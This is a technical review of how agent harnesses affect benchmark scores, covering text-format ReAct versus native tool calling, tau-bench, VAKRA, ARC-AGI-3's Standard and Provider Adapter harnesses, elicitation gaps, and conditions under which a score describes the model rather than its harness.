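Since native tool calling arrived, researchers have used "ReAct" in two senses. Some mean the 2022 text format, in which the model writes "Thought:" and "Action:" lines and the harness parses them. Others mean any loop in which a model can reason between tool calls. Inspect's react() is ReAct only in the second sense. Studies that compare "ReAct" with "tool calling" use the first sense, so they compare ReAct against a loop much like react().

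*Live API-Bench* (Elder, Murthi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "ReAct" even more loosely. It compares "ReACT agents", which call one tool at a time and see each result, with models that write out all their calls in advance. On database questions that each needed a single call, GPT-4o completed 38% without a loop and 50% with one. That gain comes from seeing the results of calls, so it isn't evidence for either text or native calls.

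### What changes at each step

| Step | Text format | Native tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | In the prompt | In a separate field, within the provider's limits |
| Action | A line of text for the harness to parse | A structured call with a name and arguments |
| Common formatting error | A missing tag or label | Invalid JSON (the notation for structured data) in the arguments |
| Several actions at once | Usually one action per reply | Some models return several calls |
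| Reasoning | A "Thought:" line | Ordinary text beside the call, internal reasoning, or none |
| Earlier reasoning | Stays in the context like other text | Internal reasoning stays only if the harness or provider sends it back |
| End of the run | A "Final Answer" line | A submit tool, or the first reply without a call |

The native interface also has problems. GPT-4o accepted tool names of at most 64 characters, which led Elder and colleagues to try putting the tools in the prompt as well. In *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) could not run Google's Gemini models in native mode, because the tool descriptions were incompatible with the models' parser.

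The interface can also change which mistakes a model makes. Elder and colleagues tested GPT-4o without a loop on questions that needed a sequence of general-purpose calls, providing the same tools either natively or in the prompt. The share of its calls that named the right function at the right point rose from 31% with prompted tools to 90% with native ones. Its score for filling in the arguments of correctly chosen functions fell from 0.71 to 0.42, and it completed 3% of the tasks with either interface.

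The treatment of earlier reasoning is easy to miss, because it changes the definition of the loop. In the text format, one turn with a thought â_t, an action a_t and an observation o_{t+1} extends the context to

c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

A reasoning model, meaning one trained to reason at length before it replies, produces internal reasoning r_t instead of or in addition to the written thought. If the harness sends r_t back with the next call, the update has the same form. If it doesn't, and the model writes no other text, the update is

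c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

This is the same update an act-only agent makes. The reasoning affects one action and is then dropped, so the model has to work out its other conclusions again. If the budget task had a fourth turn, the model would have to notice again that the figures in the 2025 file are in thousands. Inspect can keep or drop the reasoning, depending on its compaction settings.

### The tau-bench audit

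tau-bench is a benchmark from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The agent serves customers of a shop or an airline, a second language model plays the customer, and the grader compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. The software offers four agent strategies. "Tool-calling" is a native loop, and "few-shot" adds exemplars. "Act" and "react" both use text, but only "react" asks for a thought before each action.

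Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models with all four strategies as part of a wider argument about when a score describes a model. They changed only the agent-strategy flag between runs of the same model. The simulated customer was always Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also one of the agents tested.

| Strategy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | Tasks solved, all models |
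|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 31 of 45 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 | 28 of 45 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 | 29 of 45 |
| React | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 | 21 of 45 |

Each score is a multiple of one fifteenth, which matches the stated sample of the first 15 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks, each run once. All three models scored lowest with react. GPT-4o had the largest drop, from 10 tasks solved with tool-calling to 6 with react, a difference of 0.267 in score. It tied with Sonnet under act and scored below both Claude models under react.

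Judging by the totals, the text format itself seems to have done little harm. Agents solved two fewer of the 45 tasks with text calls and no thoughts than with native calls, and another eight fewer when thoughts were added to the text. Error handling probably doesn't explain react's low scores, because a malformed call ends the run under the tool-calling strategy but not under react. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern on ALFWorld.

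Fifteen tasks are too few to be sure of any of this. GPT-4o solved six tasks only with tool-calling and two only with react. If the strategies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 29% of the time. The other two models' splits are even weaker evidence. Across all three models, there were 15 successes only with tool-calling and 5 only with react. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, but this figure treats the results as independent, and the models attempted the same 15 tasks. The calculation also compares two strategies picked because they stood out in the results. When Zhang and colleagues reran Sonnet with tool-calling and changed nothing, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867.

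They also calculate that the strategy accounts for 2.9% of the variance in outcomes and the model for 0.8%, and infer that the method of measurement matters more here than the model. These figures are weak evidence for that inference, because with 180 runs, four equally good strategies would account for up to 1.7% of the variance on average by chance, and three equally good models for up to 1.1%. The audit gives good reason to avoid comparing tau-bench scores across strategies and to test the react setting on all 115 tasks, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much written thoughts lower scores.

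Older results from tau-bench, released in 2024, are partly similar. Its developers tested several OpenAI models on the retail tasks, using zero-shot prompts for the text strategies. The strongest models did better with native tool calling than with text. But within the text format, writing thoughts helped, and the developers suggested that the thoughts made unfamiliar observations easier to connect to the next action.

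Later scores for GPT-4o reverse that second finding. Wizwand's *Tool-use performance on Tau-bench Retail (test)*, a collection of published results, lists September 2024 retail pass rates of 65.2% with native calling, 63.1% with act and 54.4% with react. The corresponding airline scores were 42.0%, 36.5% and 32.5%. A newer release of GPT-4o or a different simulated customer could explain the change. Sierra's *tau-bench* code page lists a retail score of 60.4% for GPT-4o with tool calling but only question marks for act and react, so it can't be used to compare the three methods on those tasks.

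### Two larger comparisons

Guo and colleagues tested seven models in both formats on 600 requests that required tools such as search and data services. The tools used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside software. Agents could take up to 30 actions per request, and another language model graded their answers.

| Model | Text ReAct (%) | Native tool calling (%) | Difference |
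|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.8 | 30.7 | +2.9 |
| o3-mini | 51.2 | 50.0 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.7 | 53.0 | +4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.2 | 58.0 | +8.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.3 | 42.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.7 | 40.2 | −24.5 |

Differences below about six points could easily be chance, which leaves one model that clearly did better with native calls and two that did better with text. The format also changed the ranking. Qwen3 ranked first of the seven models with text and sixth with native calls.

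Guo and colleagues trace many of Qwen3's failures with native calls to replies that lacked a necessary tool call. Their loop treats the first reply without a call as the final answer, so one missed call ended the run. Inspect's submit() tool exists to catch this mistake, and a harness that prompted the model to continue might have recovered much of the loss. The loss was also concentrated in requests that drew on several servers, where the list of tools was close to the usual limit of 128. On those requests Qwen3 averaged 57% in text and 17% with native calls, compared with 72% and 63% on requests that needed only one server. The 24.5-point difference therefore reflects the combination of model, format, stopping rule and tool list, and should not be read as the value of written thoughts.

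In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion about how much the format matters. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on tasks from eight scientific domains, including molecular simulation and the identification of unknown ions. One harness put thoughts and tool calls in a single stream of text, and the other used native calls, with the same tools, tasks and surrounding logic. In nearly every domain, scores varied more between models than between formats.

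Ríos-García and colleagues then fitted a statistical model of success. The models' reasoning ability, estimated from separate test questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance. The domain and breadth of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%. They conclude that work on the harness cannot fix the weaknesses they found.

For the choice between these two simple formats, 1.5% is plausible as an average, but large effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The statistical model, as they describe it, includes a single effect for each format, shared by all three language models. If the same approach were applied to the seven models of Guo and colleagues, the estimate would be that native calling lowers scores by 2.7 points on average, although the actual differences range from a loss of 24.5 to a gain of 8.8. Shares of variance also depend on which models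 and harnesses are compared. If the models differ greatly in ability and the two harnesses are similar, the choice of model will always appear to matter much more than the choice of harness.

Malformed responses are another reason for caution. They affected 41% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs, 6.2% of GPT-4o's and 0.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Most had invalid JSON in tool arguments or, in the text format, missing closing tags. GPT-4o averaged 0.28 errors per run, or four to five in each run that had any, so a model that made one error in a run tended to make more. The harness did not constrain the output or retry with repairs, and Ríos-García and colleagues say the scores are therefore not the best each model could achieve. Some of the gap between GPT-OSS-120B and Claude may come from formatting errors that a more robust harness would have corrected, and their analysis would count that part as a difference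 between models.

Their rule for a full context window could also treat the formats differently. It shortens earlier messages to 100 characters, except the model's own, so a finding the model wrote in a thought is kept, but one that appears only in a tool's output may be lost. On long tasks, a native agent that returns calls without text would lose more information than an agent that writes down its findings, for reasons unrelated to how either requests a tool.

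### Models that reason without being asked

A reasoning model can reason only before its first tool call, or it can also reason after each tool result, which developers call interleaved reasoning. Interleaved reasoning gives the loop ReAct's structure even without an instruction to think in the prompt. If the prompt also requires a "Thought:" line, the model is prompted to reason again, in a format it may have seen less of in training than its own reasoning format.

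The comparison by Guo and colleagues included four reasoning models: o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and a version of Qwen3 trained for reasoning. The two Claude models had a budget of 8,192 tokens for internal reasoning. In the text format, all four could reason internally and then write a thought. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 8.8 points lower in text than with native calls, and o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no clear difference. Only Qwen3 did better in text, and missed tool calls explain at least part of its gap. These results do not suggest that requiring a written thought helps a model that already reasons, but the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the thought because the whole interface changed with it.

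tau-bench's developers tried something closer to a clean test in 2024. They kept native tool calling and added a "think" function, which let the model write down a thought as if it were calling a tool. Scores did not improve. The developers suspected that most models of the time had no training in reasoning of this kind, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

Written thoughts could still be useful to a reasoning model as memory. In the text loop of Guo and colleagues, the harness sent the model the request and all earlier thoughts, actions and observations, but not its earlier internal reasoning. A conclusion therefore reached the next step only if the model wrote it in a thought. This benefit should mostly disappear if a harness replays all internal reasoning. Evaluators can also read written thoughts. Ríos-García and colleagues analyzed how agents reason using only text-format runs,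 because those runs contained explicit reasoning steps.

Inspect's one-sentence request for reasoning is much weaker than the text format's compulsory "Thought:" line, so the losses with tau-bench's react strategy are poor evidence that Inspect's sentence does harm. The sentence probably makes little difference to a current reasoning model. Testing this would require a built-in tool-calling loop that keeps the same tools and stopping rule throughout and varies three settings: internal reasoning on or off, the sentence present or absent, and earlier reasoning kept or dropped. Comparing all eight combinations would separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of asking for it and keeping it in later turns.

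### What "we used ReAct" leaves out

A reader who wants to reproduce or compare a ReAct score needs to know:

- whether the harness parses actions from text or receives native calls, and whether the prompt contains exemplars;
- the exact wording of any instruction to think;
- whether internal reasoning was on, with what budget, and whether the model could reason again after a tool result;
- how much earlier reasoning went back to the model, and what the harness cut when the context filled up;
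- how the harness handled malformed calls, several calls at once and replies without a call;
- the step limit and the rule for ending a run.

A methods section can describe this in a few lines, for example: "We ran a zero-shot loop with native tool calling and no instruction to think. Internal reasoning was on, with a budget of 8,192 tokens per call. The harness returned all earlier reasoning to the model, executed parallel calls in order, and sent malformed calls back with an error message. A run ended when the model called submit() or after 50 turns."

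## Benchmarks that give every model the same zero-shot loop

The choice of format alone can change which model comes first, so evaluators who want to compare models try to run them all in the same harness, but until recently they rarely succeeded. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, chose nine models and nine agent benchmarks for a public leaderboard. Earlier researchers had run four or more of those models in one harness on only two of the benchmarks. On the other seven, readers who compared published scores were mostly comparing combinations of model and harness.

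### Why evaluators choose this loop

Benchmarks usually give every model the same zero-shot ReAct loop because the loop adds little of its own. Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026) chose ReAct for *VAKRA*, an IBM benchmark, because it works with any model and has no built-in planner, so the scores should reflect the model rather than the engineering around it. They also argue that an explicit reasoning step makes the model explain its choice of tool, which helps when there are up to 328 tools. They add that the agent can correct itself because errors and empty results come back as observations.

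The last two reasons need qualification. VAKRA's LangGraph agent gives the model structured tool definitions, so the model may call a tool without writing out its reasoning, as with react(). The agent can also correct only the mistakes it can see. A misspelt parameter produces an error message, but a valid call with the wrong customer's name returns a normal-looking answer about the wrong customer. Feeding errors back is still very useful. On two of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent went on to solve the task.

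UK AISI gives a reason from experience in its guide to react(), which says it can be "surprisingly difficult" to hand-tune an agent that beats the plain loop on a diverse set of tasks. A harness built for one benchmark may well beat it on that benchmark. But if the plain loop is so hard to beat, the developer of a more complex agent has to run it as a control to check whether a good score is due entirely to the model.

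These are reasons to use ReAct, but not to run it zero-shot. In *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis*, Roy, Bansal and colleagues (2024) wanted to use exemplars but could not write them. Their agent had to work out why one of a large company's cloud services had failed, using the title and description of an incident report and a tool for retrieving other documents. An engineer would start by collecting logs and other data that the report does not contain. A worked example restricted to the title and description would have had to give a cause that the text did not support, which might have taught the model to guess. They had also planned to base the exemplars on incidents in their evaluation set, which they would then have had to remove from the test.

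The official few-shot agent for tau-bench, the customer-service benchmark, loads solved airline conversations from a file that contained examples from the test set. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent when they discovered the overlap. It was not apparent from the accuracy scores, and they found it only when they used a language model to search the transcripts. They excluded the agent from their analysis, and the leaderboard's page, *TAU-bench Airline*, records the removal of its results in December 2025.

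Zhang and colleagues also included the few-shot agent in their audit. They note that the overlapping file covers airline tasks, whereas they tested retail tasks, but they still advise caution with their few-shot results. In their small sample, the few-shot agent solved slightly fewer tasks than the plain tool-calling loop, so there is no sign that leaked answers helped it.

A zero-shot prompt prevents only this one leak. The model may still have seen the test during training, and an agent with web access can look up the answers. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases where an agent had come across the reference answer online.

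### VAKRA: eleven models in one loop

VAKRA contains more than 8,000 executable functions that query real databases in 62 subject areas, and each area has a set of searchable documents. Naik and colleagues ran eleven models in the same LangGraph ReAct agent, with the same time limit per question. The agent receives its tools and any rules for using them, but no hint about how many steps a question takes or whether it requires a document search.

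The questions come in five settings. In the endpoint setting, one call is nearly enough to answer a question, but the agent has to find the right tool among about 116. Two compositional settings take about four calls per question. One offers 26 fairly specific functions, and the other offers nine general functions with many arguments. The remaining two settings require chains of endpoint calls, and one of them also involves document searches and rules about which sources the agent may use.

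To score a run, the harness reruns the agent's tool calls and checks whether the results contain the necessary information, so any valid sequence of calls counts. GPT-OSS-120B, which is also one of the models tested, judges unclear cases and the final answers.

| Setting (number of test questions) | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5-397B | Granite 4 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
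| Endpoints (1,597) | 70.4 | 60.3 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| 26 specific functions (549) | 51.0 | 38.6 | 35.3 | 42.3 | 28.1 |
| Nine general functions (1,397) | 50.0 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 47.8 | 26.1 |
| Chains of endpoint calls (869) | 52.4 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 30.0 | 26.2 |
| Chains with documents and rules (644) | 26.0 | 16.7 | 17.3 | 16.6 | 12.4 |

GPT-5.5 has the highest score in every setting, although its lead over Qwen3.5 with the nine general functions could be due to chance. Below first place, the order depends on the tools, even though every model runs in the same loop. Gemini 3 Flash scored 13.6 points higher than Qwen3.5 on endpoints and 8.8 points lower with the general functions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Granite 4 Small, a small IBM model, tied on endpoints but were 12 points apart with the general functions. The comparison is incomplete near the top because Naik and colleagues ran Claude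 Opus 4.7 on only some of the questions to save money.

They also report how many questions an agent still had right after each of four successive checks. With the nine general functions, the results for six of the models were:

| Still correct after checking | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GLM-5.1 | Granite 4 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tools | 86.6 | 91.8 | 69.0 | 82.5 | 85.1 | 78.2 |
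| Names of arguments | 83.3 | 88.0 | 47.7 | 51.8 | 53.3 | 39.2 |
| Values of arguments | 64.1 | 72.2 | 47.1 | 49.5 | 52.5 | 34.1 |
| Final answer | 50.0 | 47.8 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 39.3 | 26.1 |

The ten models with complete results split into two groups of five. Models in one group, which includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost 21 to 39 points on argument names and about 5 or fewer on argument values. Models in the other, which includes GPT-5.5, lost fewer than 4 points on names and 16 to 31 on values. Such a clean split suggests that the groups make different versions of a similar mistake. For example, some models may leave out an argument that others fill in wrongly.

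This could come from the models themselves or from how each provider's interface handles optional arguments. A harness that rejected incomplete calls and prompted for the missing argument might raise the first group's scores but not the second's. Naik and colleagues conclude that models fail mostly at reasoning about language, not at the mechanics of calling tools, but this seems less certain in this setting than they suggest.

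The results on questions that a rule makes unanswerable raise a similar doubt. The published percentages imply 82 such questions. The best model handled 17.1% of them correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash handled 2.4%, or two questions each. Naik and colleagues infer that even leading models fail to notice when a rule leaves them without an answer. That may be right, but the prompt could also be at fault, since every model did badly with the same one. Trying a second prompt would be an easy way to find out.

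VAKRA therefore ranks models by how they perform in one loop with particular tools. It doesn't show how much better each could do in another harness, or whether GPT-5.5 would still lead if every model had a harness that suited it.

### Equal treatment that favours some models

The main objection to fixed-loop benchmarks is that the same loop can suit one model better than another. Using the same harness for every model rules out a better harness as the reason one model scores higher. But the harness still affects the scores, because models respond differently to the same prompt, tools and memory.

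In AssistantBench, for example, every model is instructed not to guess, which penalises the more cautious ones. Kapoor and colleagues found that this instruction lowered the accuracy of some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which declined to answer even after finding the right information because it was uncertain whether the information was sufficient.

Identical settings may also have different effects across providers. Kapoor and colleagues used the LiteLLM library to call all their models through the same code. LiteLLM translates "high" reasoning effort into a budget of 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models, but OpenAI does not disclose what "high" means for its own. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped support for an argument that tells a model where to stop writing. Text-format ReAct loops often depend on this argument to keep the model from inventing its own observation,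 so several harnesses that had worked with older models broke.

OpenAI's models may have been at a further disadvantage on the same leaderboard because its agents used OpenAI's older completions interface, which Kapoor and colleagues list as a limitation. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recommends the newer Responses interface, which makes it easy to keep a model's internal reasoning between tool calls. If the leaderboard's agents lost that reasoning, its scores for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 may be too low.

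Evaluators could instead tune a harness for each model, but then the scores would depend on how much work went into each harness. An evaluator who knows one company's models well will probably tune the harnesses for those models better, and readers would find that bias harder to detect than a flaw in a single published loop.

### Scores as lower bounds

Evaluators often reply that a fixed-loop score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. To make this precise, let S(m, h) be the expected score of model m in harness h, and let C(m) be its score in the best possible harness:

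C(m) = max over h of S(m, h)

Any fixed loop h₀ therefore satisfies S(m, h₀) ≤ C(m). The difference, g(m) = C(m) − S(m, h₀), is the elicitation gap. Elicitation is the work of adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out what a model can do.

This reply supports statements such as "the model can solve at least half of these tasks" and warns against concluding that a model cannot solve the rest. It doesn't rescue the ranking. For two models m₁ and m₂,

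C(m₁) − C(m₂) = [S(m₁, h₀) − S(m₂, h₀)] + [g(m₁) − g(m₂)]

The model that scores lower in the shared loop may still be the more capable of the two. This happens when it would improve more than the other model with a setup that suited it better, by more than the difference in their scores. A benchmark that uses only one loop can't measure that improvement.

The inequality also assumes that recorded successes are real. Leaked answers can raise a score above the best the model could legitimately achieve, and so can luck in a small sample.

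A fault in the harness can also lower scores so much that the bound is true but almost useless. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes one in the general-purpose harness that Kapoor and colleagues built for several benchmarks. On tau-bench's airline tasks, the harness often closed episodes in a way that skipped grading. Only about half were graded, and the leaderboard recorded the rest as failures. If the success rate was the same in graded and ungraded episodes, an agent that solved 60% of its tasks would have scored about 30%.

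Roy and colleagues use "lower bound" in a narrower sense. Their agent lacked access to the diagnostic services that engineers use, which a better prompt would not have made up for, so its results are a lower bound on what an agent with those services could do.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has taken unusual care over elicitation. It measures a model's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the duration of the tasks that the model can complete with a given probability, such as 50%. Duration here means how long a task takes a skilled person. METR's researchers treat measured horizons as lower bounds that depend on elicitation, and they spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models they evaluated. At that rate, tuning a harness for each of VAKRA's eleven models would take at least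 eleven engineer-weeks, which helps to explain why most benchmarks use a single loop.

METR has also looked for evidence that its bounds are too low. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised coding agents. Neither appeared to give Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's default harnesses, one of which is a ReAct loop. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it relied partly on OpenAI's assurances that METR had not missed any elicitation technique. These checks make it less likely that METR greatly underestimated the models concerned. However, the first covers only the harnesses METR tried, and the second relies on assurances from the model's own developer.

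Other work suggests much larger gaps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) extrapolates two trends on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The low-elicitation trend comes from 17 models in one simple harness, and the high-elicitation trend comes from other groups' entries on the public leaderboard. The forecast scores for January 2026 were 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, they were 55% and 66%.

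The 33-point difference on SWE-bench Verified is a forecast, not a measurement of one model in two harnesses. Some of it probably reflects selection, since developers tend to submit their best results to a leaderboard. METR's finding doesn't contradict it, because METR used different tasks and compared its default harnesses with general coding products, not with agents that developers had entered for a particular benchmark. The forecast gap on Cybench is only a third as large, so readers can't apply a standard correction to fixed-loop scores.

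### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the agent must discover the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how efficiently it completes levels compared with human players. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, originally tested every model in a deliberately generic harness.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly there. The harness discarded the model's internal reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of its moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game largely afresh each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, which in long games removed the record of early moves.

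OpenAI reran the public games, retaining the internal reasoning and replacing the deletions with compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, and it reports the combined effect of the two changes, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. But the explanation is convincing, and ARC Prize largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet said harnesses designed for the benchmark are still not allowed, but general settings available to every user of a provider's interface are fair.

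ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-6 Astra's scores on non-public games in both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

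| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The gap is more than 35 points at every level of reasoning effort. Every adapter run also cost less than the cheapest Standard run. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but very little in the adapter, where scores had almost no room to improve. An evaluator who saw only the Standard results would have concluded that Astra needs heavy reasoning to play these games.

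The drop from 35.2% with no reasoning effort to 17.5% with low effort is odd. The harness keeps the model's notes but deletes its internal reasoning, so at low effort the model may lose some conclusions that it would otherwise have written in its notes. If so, the notes serve as memory, much as written thoughts do in a text-format ReAct loop.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare with the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed for it. Both measurements are legitimate, but headlines rarely make clear which one a score comes from. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, but that word would hardly describe its 62.7% score with the other harness.

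ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% for November 2026. Scores this high presumably come from the adapter.

A lead of 2.3 points so close to the maximum is weak evidence that one model is better at these games. The Standard harness leaves more room to separate strong models, since GPT-6 Astra reached only 62.7% in it. It could also rank these two models in the opposite order if one of them depends less on retained reasoning. But Standard scores partly reflect how well a model performs after losing its own reasoning, and developers can prevent that loss by changing a setting.

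## Formal arguments: when a score describes the model and not the harness

Giving every model the same harness does not guarantee that the scores describe the models. The harness may do the important work itself, or the scorer may reward the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues, whose tau-bench audit was one part of a wider argument, set out conditions for reading a score as evidence about a model. They write the score as

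S(m, c, j)

where m is the model, c is the harness (not the context, as in earlier formulas) and j is the scorer. A leaderboard publishes S for one harness and one scorer, and readers usually treat the result as a property of m alone.

### Two propositions

Both propositions concern the decisions on which success depends, such as whether to retry a failed request.

The first argument describes a benchmark whose scores give no information about models. In this benchmark, the harness makes all these decisions, the model only fills in a template, and the scorer checks only the format of the work and the agent's own report on it. Two models that fill in the template equivalently get the same score, so no analysis of the leaderboard can tell them apart.

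The second argument describes a benchmark that measures models. Suppose the model makes all these decisions, the scorer always gives better work a higher score, and a random seed makes the environment repeatable. Then any difference between two models' scores on the same seed comes from a difference in what the models did.

Together these give a condition that an evaluator can check:

D_claimed ⊆ D_model

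A score describes the model only if the harness leaves to the model every decision the benchmark is meant to measure. If the harness controls one of those decisions, the evaluator can either let the model make it or report the result as a system score. For example, suppose a benchmark is meant to test how well models keep track of long tasks, but the harness uses compaction, which determines which old tool results the model can still see. The evaluator should either let the model manage its own notes or report the score as that of the model with compaction.

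A plain ReAct loop does well by this standard, since the model decides which tool to call, whether to retry and when to submit. But these decisions must also vary and affect the score. In one test, Zhang and colleagues let models either retry a failed request or skip the page. The models never skipped in 120 episodes, so the test could not measure how well they chose.

### ComtradeBench

Zhang and colleagues developed these ideas after finding faults in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. Its agents collect trade records from a simulated online service. They must fetch every page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records. The original harness did all of this automatically. Claude and Kimi models both scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

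The original scorer never compared the submitted records with the correct ones. It checked, for instance, whether the number of records matched what the agent had declared, and it gave credit for logging a retry. On one task, 2,345 invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648.

To separate the two faults, Zhang and colleagues ran seven models on a task with duplicate records, using five seeds per model. They combined the original harness and a new one with the original scorer and a new one. The new harness left every step to the model. The new scorer used

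F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of submitted records that are correct and R is the share of correct records that the agent submitted.

| Harness | Model | F1 | Original scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Each of the seven | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| New | Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 0.902 |
| New | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.948 |
| New | GPT-5 | 1.000 | 0.768 |
| New | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 0.781 |
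| New | GPT-4o | 0.400 | 0.614 |
| New | GPT-4o-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| New | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.000 | 0.523 |

With the original harness, every model submitted identical data, so a better scorer could not separate them. Changing only the harness spread the scores, but they did not accurately reflect the quality of the data. Four models with perfect data scored from 0.768 to 0.948, while Llama, which submitted nothing correct, scored 0.523. Only changing both the harness and the scorer separated the models by the quality of their work.

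The harness alone was enough to cause the ties, because any consistent scorer must give identical submissions the same score. The first proposition therefore needs only its assumption about the harness. The scorer's fault matters once the submissions differ. It also seems to be less common, since only one of the nine benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues classified, ComtradeBench, relied purely on format and self-report.

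### What the propositions leave open

The second proposition links a difference in scores to the models' behaviour, but not to a specific ability. Leaving every step to the model also gives it more mechanical work. In ComtradeBench's new harness, the model had to write out all the cleaned records in one tool call. Llama collected about 83% of the records when the harness wrote the file, but submitted an empty file when it had to write one itself. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence of how it handles failed requests.

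On a larger task, this extra work caused every model that attempted it to fail. The task had 750 records of about 54 tokens each, roughly 40,000 tokens in total, but the harness allowed only 6,000 tokens of output, or 12,000 for reasoning models. These limits capped even a perfect agent's score at 0.26 and 0.46, respectively. Zhang and colleagues excluded the task from their main results. It meets the proposition's conditions about decisions and scoring, but one model could outscore another on it just because the evaluator gave it a larger output limit. Bare ReAct loops carry the same risk whenever they make a model copy or format material that a practical harness would handle.

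The harness also influences decisions that it leaves to the model. In each of 30 runs on the duplicates task, GPT-4o first requested page 0 from a service whose pages start at 1. The error message carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault. In 14 runs the model eventually tried page 1 and solved the task, and in the other 16 it repeated the same request until it gave up. A clearer error message might have prevented many of these failures. The second proposition thus supports a claim about how a model behaves in a particular harness, and a different harness could change the ranking.

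A difference between models on one seed may also be due to chance. The seed determines the environment's faults but not the randomness in a model's output, so the difference may disappear when the evaluator runs the models again.

### Splitting up the variation in scores

To find out how far a ranking depends on the harness, evaluators have to run several models in several harnesses. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this for medical tasks. They define a harness h as three procedures that act on a state s_t, which includes the history, the files and the remaining budget:

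- **Context:** C_h builds the text that the model sees, c_t = C_h(s_t).
- **Update:** U_h carries out the model's action a_t and produces the observation o_t and the next state s_{t+1}.
- **Termination:** T_h decides whether to stop.

The model supplies only the action, drawn from π_m(a_t | c_t). In a plain ReAct loop, C_h returns the prompt and the full history, U_h runs the tool call and appends its result, and T_h stops the run when the model submits or reaches the step limit.

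Wang and colleagues then split each score into five parts:

y_{mhσ} = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_{mh} + ε_{mhσ}

Here y is the average score of model m in harness h on run σ, and μ is the average of all scores. α_m is the model's average minus μ, and β_h is the harness's average minus μ. The model-harness interaction, γ_{mh}, is what remains of the pair's average score after subtracting μ, α_m and β_h. ε is the score of a single run minus the pair's average.

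An invented example with two models and two loops shows why the interaction matters:

| | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Model B | 52 | 58 | 55 |
| Average | 56 | 54 | 55 |

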